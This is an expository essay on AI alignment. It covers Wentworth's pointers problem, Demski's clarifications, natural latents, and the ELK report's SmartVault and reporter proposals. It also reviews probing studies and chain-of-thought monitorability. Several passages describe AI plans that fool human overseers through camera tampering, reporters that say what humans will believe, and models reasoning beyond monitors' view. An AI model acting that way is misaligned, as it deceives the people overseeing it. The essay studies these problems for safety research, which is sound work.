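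### The pointers problem

All these proposals assume that the programmers can say what they want. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, starts from goals that people hold without being able to define them. He models a person as an idealized agent with a causal model of the world, made up of variables X. The person chooses the action *a* that maximizes

E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

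which is the expected utility if the person sets the action variable A to *a*. Most of the variables in X are latent, meaning that the person infers them without observing them directly. Eyes receive light and ears receive vibrations, but people care about trees and cars and other people.

The person never works out the whole model. A computer program can define an infinite list and calculate only the entries it needs, and Wentworth thinks people treat the world similarly. If utility is a sum with one term for each stranger, a decision that affects only the third stranger depends only on the third term. People can therefore value the happiness of someone in Mumbai whom they will never meet or think about. But because that value never affects their choices, an AI that watches those choices cannot learn how large it is.

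Expected utility is only a person's estimate, and people care about the actual value. Suppose someone pays for a plaque with their name on it to leave the solar system on a spacecraft. If a technician removed the plaque just before launch, the customer would never find out, but their wish would still be unfulfilled. But the actual value people care about is the value of a variable in their own model, and that variable may not correspond to anything outside the model. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, and not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help.

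The latent variables in a person's model of the world feel to that person like pointers to things in the world. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or which variables in another model, they correspond to, if any, and what that correspondence means. If an AI built to help the person plans with the person's model, that model's mistakes will affect its predictions, but if it plans with its own model, the variables the person cares about may not exist there.

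In Wentworth's example of what can go wrong, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. People mostly see pictures of mass graves through the news, so they give low rankings to the worlds where the news covers the killing and overlook it in the others. The AI learns to maximize people's estimate of their utility, so it prefers worlds where atrocities stay out of the news.

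Ranking the AI's possible actions instead of the pictures would not solve this. People cannot work out all the consequences of an action, and their beliefs about the world may be wrong. Some actions may not fit their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's model.

If the programmers had a complete physics and could read the AI's model perfectly, both of Yudkowsky's unknowns would be gone, and they could point to the diamonds. They still could not point to happiness, because they would not know which arrangements of matter their own concept refers to. On Arbital, Yudkowsky starts with a precise goal and looks for it in the AI's model, whereas Wentworth starts with a concept in a person's model and must first find what it refers to. The two problems overlap in cases such as the chimpanzee, where Yudkowsky also asks how far a human concept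 extends.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post considered the problem very similar to de Blanc's, but with a translation from a person's model to an AI's instead of from one agent's old model to its new one. The reviewer added that people do not have a single fixed model, and proposed an alternative in which a person's utilities are defined in a loosely specified basic model, and every detailed hypothesis the person considers comes with a map back to that model. This resembles de Blanc's U∘φ, except that each hypothesis includes its map from the start. The basic model never changes, so it has to be loose enough to fit whatever the person might discover.

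### Demski's clarifications

Several readers took the pointers problem to be about different things. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separated five related problems:

- People lack the processing power to evaluate their own values fully.
- Programmers need a short specification that leads an AI to learn those values.
- Human behaviour is compatible with many different sets of values.
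- The AI's ontology may lack the things people value.
- An AI that is uncertain about people's values may have an incentive to change them.

Demski thinks Wentworth's main subject is the fourth, mixed with the first. Under this division, the genocide example mostly illustrates the first. Even if the AI and the people shared a good concept of genocide, the people would still miss the killing because they cannot inspect a whole world.

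Demski uses depression as an example of a mismatch in ontology. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. In the example, people who cannot grasp the second view want to eliminate depression, but the AI's more detailed model contains only the linked phenomena. The AI should not try to convince people that depression is gone, and it would do poorly if it used their simpler model.

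Wentworth looks for the best translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. He would have the AI use models that, *according to human beliefs*, track what people care about. For example, a patient can trust a psychiatrist's judgment of depression over their own without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The criterion is that the person expects the AI's estimate to follow the truth. If the criterion were agreement with the person's own estimate, the AI could meet it by deceiving them.

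Demski also describes a harder version of the ghost example, in which people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by saying that these please their ancestors' ghosts. On learning that there are no ghosts, they could stop worrying about the ghosts' happiness, but they might keep these other values, drop them, or keep only those they would have come to hold anyway. They might not trust their first reaction, so an AI could not determine what they should want just by predicting that reaction perfectly. A commenter replied that most people's values do not depend on any one such belief, so losing one would leave most of their values intact. That seems right about ghosts, but it is less reassuring about depression or happiness, which people care about in their own right.

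### Natural latents

Yudkowsky's hope of finding diamond in the AI's model, as category number 803,844, depends on the AI having that concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that it will. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page states the hypothesis briefly: many kinds of mind will learn approximately the same high-level concepts, because the world itself can be summarized in those terms. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result about when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains the first agent's concept.

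Two agents, Alice and Bob, predict the same two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They make identical predictions about them, but each may use a different latent variable, Λ_A or Λ_B, to explain how the parts are related. Each latent must satisfy a condition called mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

In words, once an agent knows the latent, learning about one part says nothing more about the other. A second condition, redundancy, requires that either part alone is enough to work out the latent:

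Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. By the main theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of any mediating latent Bob might use if and only if hers is natural.

Suppose two photographs show the same stone, which is either white or blue, and a separate coin toss for each photograph makes its lighting bright or dim. If Alice's latent is the stone's colour, it is natural, because she can learn the colour from either photograph, and once she knows it, one photograph gives her no further information about the other. Bob's latent might be the colour together with the lighting of the first photograph. Alice's latent is still a function of his, because he can ignore the lighting. If they swapped latents, Alice would have no guarantee that hers was a function of Bob's, because the colour alone doesn't determine the first photograph's lighting.

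The proof uses the same idea. If Alice's latent is natural, each part contains all the information in it. Bob's latent must contain any information the two parts share, so his latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Alice's guarantee must cover both choices, so she must be able to work out her latent from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

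Real cases are rarely exact, but the theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The concept is the median of the first batch, meaning the side that came up more often. The second batch almost always has the same median, so knowing it leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first median, out of roughly one bit in total.

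Temperature is a more useful example. Distant chunks of a gas in equilibrium give nearly the same temperature, and their detailed states are otherwise almost independent. A goal about temperature, like that of de Blanc's agent, should therefore survive a change of physics if the new theory makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains how they are related. Categories can work similarly. The earlier post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. By analogy, the general properties of diamond would be a natural latent between individual stones.

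Even so, the theorem guarantees only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. Programmers would still have to find it in the AI's model, where it might be very complicated, and then make the AI act on it. Natural latents also do not always exist, and the agents have to agree both on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. That is a substantial assumption when their ontologies differ. Agreement is easier if the parts are the agents' sensor readings, but redundancy then limits the theorem to concepts that can be inferred from those readings, which excludes the name on the departed spacecraft.

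*Abstractions are not Natural* makes the related objection that a person with only a sense of smell would presumably form different concepts from a sighted person who could not smell, even in the same world. This weakens the broader hypothesis that very different minds will converge on the same concepts, but it does not contradict the theorem, which covers only agents that predict the same observables.

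*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell's narrow range of examples. They often use gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, but rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although concepts like these are central to alignment. The post, written by someone learning the theory in order to build on it, proposes a list of concepts for testing each new piece of mathematics. The list includes balls in general, a particular ball named Bluey, oranges, a volume of gas, a dog named Fido, monogamy and consciousness. It leaves out verbs, adjectives and relations such as causality.

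Replies to the post suggest that even ordinary nouns may cause trouble. One reader proposed chairs, which range from stools to airline seats and share little except that one person can sit on them. A chemist can learn a great deal about other diamonds by measuring one, but could infer little about the shape or material of an airline seat from a stool. Another reader proposed honesty and asked whether someone who sets a poisoned ant trap is being dishonest. The ants are deceived, but most people would not call it a lie, perhaps because they do not think of ants as something they communicate with. The reader worried that a superintelligent AI might think of humans in the same way.

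## Training a translator between two world-models: the ELK report

Natural latents give some reason to expect familiar concepts in an AI's world-model, but programmers would still have to find them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) proposes using training to do this. Engineers would train an extra part of the AI to answer questions in ordinary language about what the AI knows, and people would use the answers to judge its plans, so nobody would have to write a goal in the AI's own terms. The report, usually called ELK, comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit then led by Paul Christiano.

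ELK also uses the example of a diamond, this one kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and devices for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot work out how to operate all the devices, so an AI operates them. The AI's predictor is a model trained to predict what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos the second model rates as good.

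Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake. If both produce the same video, they get the same rating. More cameras would help for a while, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks an approach to safety that does not depend on people adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways to fool them.

But the predictor could hardly have predicted the video without somehow representing the swap. The report calls such information latent knowledge and proposes extracting it with a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can't supply correct answers for plans that fool them, so they train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will still answer truthfully in the hard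 cases.

### Two reporters with the same score

The ELK report tests this hope on a simplified predictor. It assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, similar to those in Yudkowsky's example of a transparent prior, but that the two networks have different variables. A person's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network instead has a variable for each position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position.

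A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's description into the person's. It finds the diamond among the positions, checks which of the person's options covers that position, and answers with that option. A *human simulator* ignores the positions and answers with what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video.

| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label in the training data |
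|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | in the vault | in the vault | in the vault |
| A robber takes it in full view | in the robber's pack | in the robber's pack | in the robber's pack |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | in the robber's pack | in the vault | none, because people cannot judge the case |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which is not in the training data. They therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and the data don't favor either one. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies their mistakes.

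Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, and nothing in this one rules out the human simulator, though they do not predict that training would produce it. They concede that real networks are messier than Bayesian ones, but argue that a method that works on messy networks should also work on a simple Bayesian one.

### From better labels to ontology mismatch

The report continues as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it could fail. The builder looks for training cases that a human simulator would get wrong.

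Someone could operate the vault by hand, try to fool a colleague who watches the video, and then label the video with what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws. The operator exploits one, and the observer checks only a few others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will give the wrong answer. But the breaker can propose a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred. That reporter would match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

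The builder next gives people AI assistants that do research and explain the results, so that people can understand such attacks. The breaker replies that gradient descent, which trains a network by gradually adjusting its numerical parameters, may acquire some knowledge with far fewer resources than any research people can follow. For example, training an AI to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The authors want a solution that needs only slightly more resources than the original AI, and within that limit human understanding could fall behind the predictor's.

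People might then skip the research and have a computer search for the changes to their own network that would most improve their predictions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this speculative method *imitative generalization*. Ideally, people would learn new facts about transistors and keep their variables for diamonds and robbers. But the network that predicts best may contain no such variables, a problem the report calls *ontology mismatch*. People who adopted that network could predict the video very well and still not know how to use the network to tell whether the diamond was there.

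Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. People could run the code, watch themselves walking around, and perhaps soon recognize which parts of the computation correspond to everyday objects. The right match might "click into place". But they cannot say how people would recognize the right match for an arbitrary network, and a naive search for a reporter could still produce a human simulator.

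The report uses "ontology identification" for a special case of ELK in which the trained model predicts by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one. The main challenge in this case is to find the correspondence. Trained models might also contain learned processes that pursue their own goals, which the report treats as a separate difficulty. The authors did not know whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining problem.

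On Arbital, "ontology identification" also covers specifying the goal itself and keeping it valid under new physics. ELK asks only for honest answers about what a trained model already represents, although the report argues that even answers to very simple questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function. Of Yudkowsky's two unknowns, the report mostly addresses the unknown map. It treats a mismatch between atoms and some deeper physics as a useful illustration but unlikely in practice. It is more concerned with "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's internal categories are neither more nor less detailed versions of human ones and may not look like concepts at all.

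### Penalties and prizes

If labels cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, penalizing complexity during training might favour the translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary. But a larger predictor may need a larger dictionary, and the model of human reasoning stays the same size. With a large enough predictor, the translator could become more complex than the simulator.

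Another penalty applies to a reporter that waits for the predictor to calculate the final video. The predictor calculates what happens to the diamond first, so a reporter that waits may be reporting what people will believe rather than what happened. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, then steals the diamond only if the theft is undetectable. Once the predictor has calculated the rigging, a reporter can tell what people will believe, but not yet whether the diamond will be stolen, and the penalty favors answering at that point.

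In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win without solving the problem, as long as it overcame the counterexamples ARC had already listed.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter be required to be continuous. Suppose a robber hides the theft by raising a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. Over ten attempts, the screen goes up faster each time, first in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the camera's video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers for both. A human simulator reports the diamond missing in the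 first nine attempts and safe in the tenth. Penalizing sudden changes should therefore favour the translator.

A small change in the world is hard to define. Measuring it by the change in the predictor's internal state could fail, because the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, and inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning. The direct translator, which reports honestly, would then have to change its answers abruptly and would incur the penalty.

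ARC had hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The contest contributed more to understanding the difficulty than to solving the problem. The entries included some new tricks and counterexamples, but ARC had already considered most of the approaches. Later that year, it turned to formalizing explanations of a model's behaviour. It hoped to detect when a model predicts a safe-looking diamond for an abnormal reason, such as a rigged camera, without first translating the model's concepts.

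### Can factual answers settle a concept?

Some readers of the report suspected that a fully reliable solution would have implausibly strong consequences. They imagined a method that trains a reporter on people's answers to easy factual questions. The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Engineers could add such cases to the training data and run the method again. If every round succeeded, the process would stop only when the reporter could answer every case.

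Facts alone don't settle some of those cases. The organizers of a paragliding event might sort pilots into licensed and unlicensed, and then meet a very experienced foreign pilot with no valid licence. They could reasonably extend their categories in several ways, and the choice depends on what they want the categories for.

Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its body cannot use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm. To treat the two cases differently, a reporter would have to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds, but its training data contained only factual answers. A reporter that declined to judge unfamiliar cases would need the same knowledge to recognize which cases to decline.

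The readers who made this argument did not find a formal proof, and the repeated rounds are its weakest part. Answers derived from the original data add no new information, and if each is only 99% certain, errors accumulate. But the point about values, also illustrated by the carbon-14 example, does not depend on the rounds.

Christiano and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by restricting the problem. They count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, has the knowledge to answer it correctly, and still gives an answer that is unambiguously wrong. The question should be about something concrete, and the case should be a central example. A stolen diamond with a fake in its place qualifies, but a diamond ground to dust and left in the vault does not. The reporter may call the second case ambiguous, and the AI can look for a plan under which the diamond is clearly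 safe.

This seems a good answer for the SmartVault. It is less complete for the dog, because an owner who knows nothing about mirror-image molecules would not see that "healthy" had become ambiguous. "Will the dog be able to eat?" is a factual question with a clear answer, and an honest reporter's answer would expose the problem, but the owner would have to think to ask it.

### What trained models represent

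When the ELK report appeared, researchers could recognize some of the computations inside large language models but could not recognize many others. The report says that the models might mostly use human concepts, and that some of their thinking might be quite alien. Later experiments on small models show that a model can predict accurately without using familiar concepts.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search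 found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search did recover Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities.

The researchers also trained networks on moves from the board game Othello. When they trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the reconstructed board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. A network can predict legal moves without distinguishing boards that allow the same moves. Anyone using the network to find out what is on a particular square would therefore be relying on a distinction that was of little use for predicting moves.

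In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the network's failure to learn a force law depended on how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler had done. With only the most recent positions, it formed internal representations of Newtonian forces. Programmers looking for "force" would be much more likely to find it in the network with the short history, although both networks learned to predict orbits. Designers can apparently influence a model's ontology, at least when they already know which concepts they want. Neither study shows how a large model trained on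 human writing represents diamonds or people.

Other researchers have tested whether something like a simple reporter can find the concept of truth in a language model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One of their methods was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They fitted the probe to easy labelled statements about which of two things is larger, then applied it to harder tasks.

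The probe ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones well on the larger model, scoring 0.87 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.67 on the smaller one. The researchers also gave the smaller model school maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and added a remark that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The remark cut the accuracy of most methods, including some that used no labels, by more than 10 percentage points, whereas extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points. On political statements, nearly every method tracked political leaning better than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness.

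A probe that tracks a character's opinion instead of the arithmetic makes an error much like the human simulator's. The researchers also mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, which have no factual answer, and found that the methods were about equally confident on both. This result matters for ELK's restriction to unambiguous cases, because a reporter has to detect an ambiguous question before it can decline to answer. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture was artificial. They also knew the right answers to the factual questions, so they did not test knowledge that people lack, and they did not study models that deliberately interfere with the probe.

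*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows that its method, which uses no human labels, can fail even when the concept is simple. The researchers pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge which of two poems was better, without telling it about the preference. The method did no better than chance. The model surely had a concept of the sun, but nothing in the task connected that concept to "better".

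The closest present-day counterparts to ELK's reporter are the systems in *Activation Oracles* (2025), language models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In one task, an oracle has to extract a secret word that the other model hints at but never states. Good scores are hard to interpret because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains, an oracle may reconstruct the text around the activations and answer from that text alone. It would then get the right answers without reporting anything the other model had worked out, much as a human simulator answers from the video.

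Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people another way to see what concepts they use. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The institute found that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text. People can therefore learn less about a model's concepts by reading what it writes. The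 results are not evidence of an alien ontology, though, because a model could do this unwritten work with familiar concepts.
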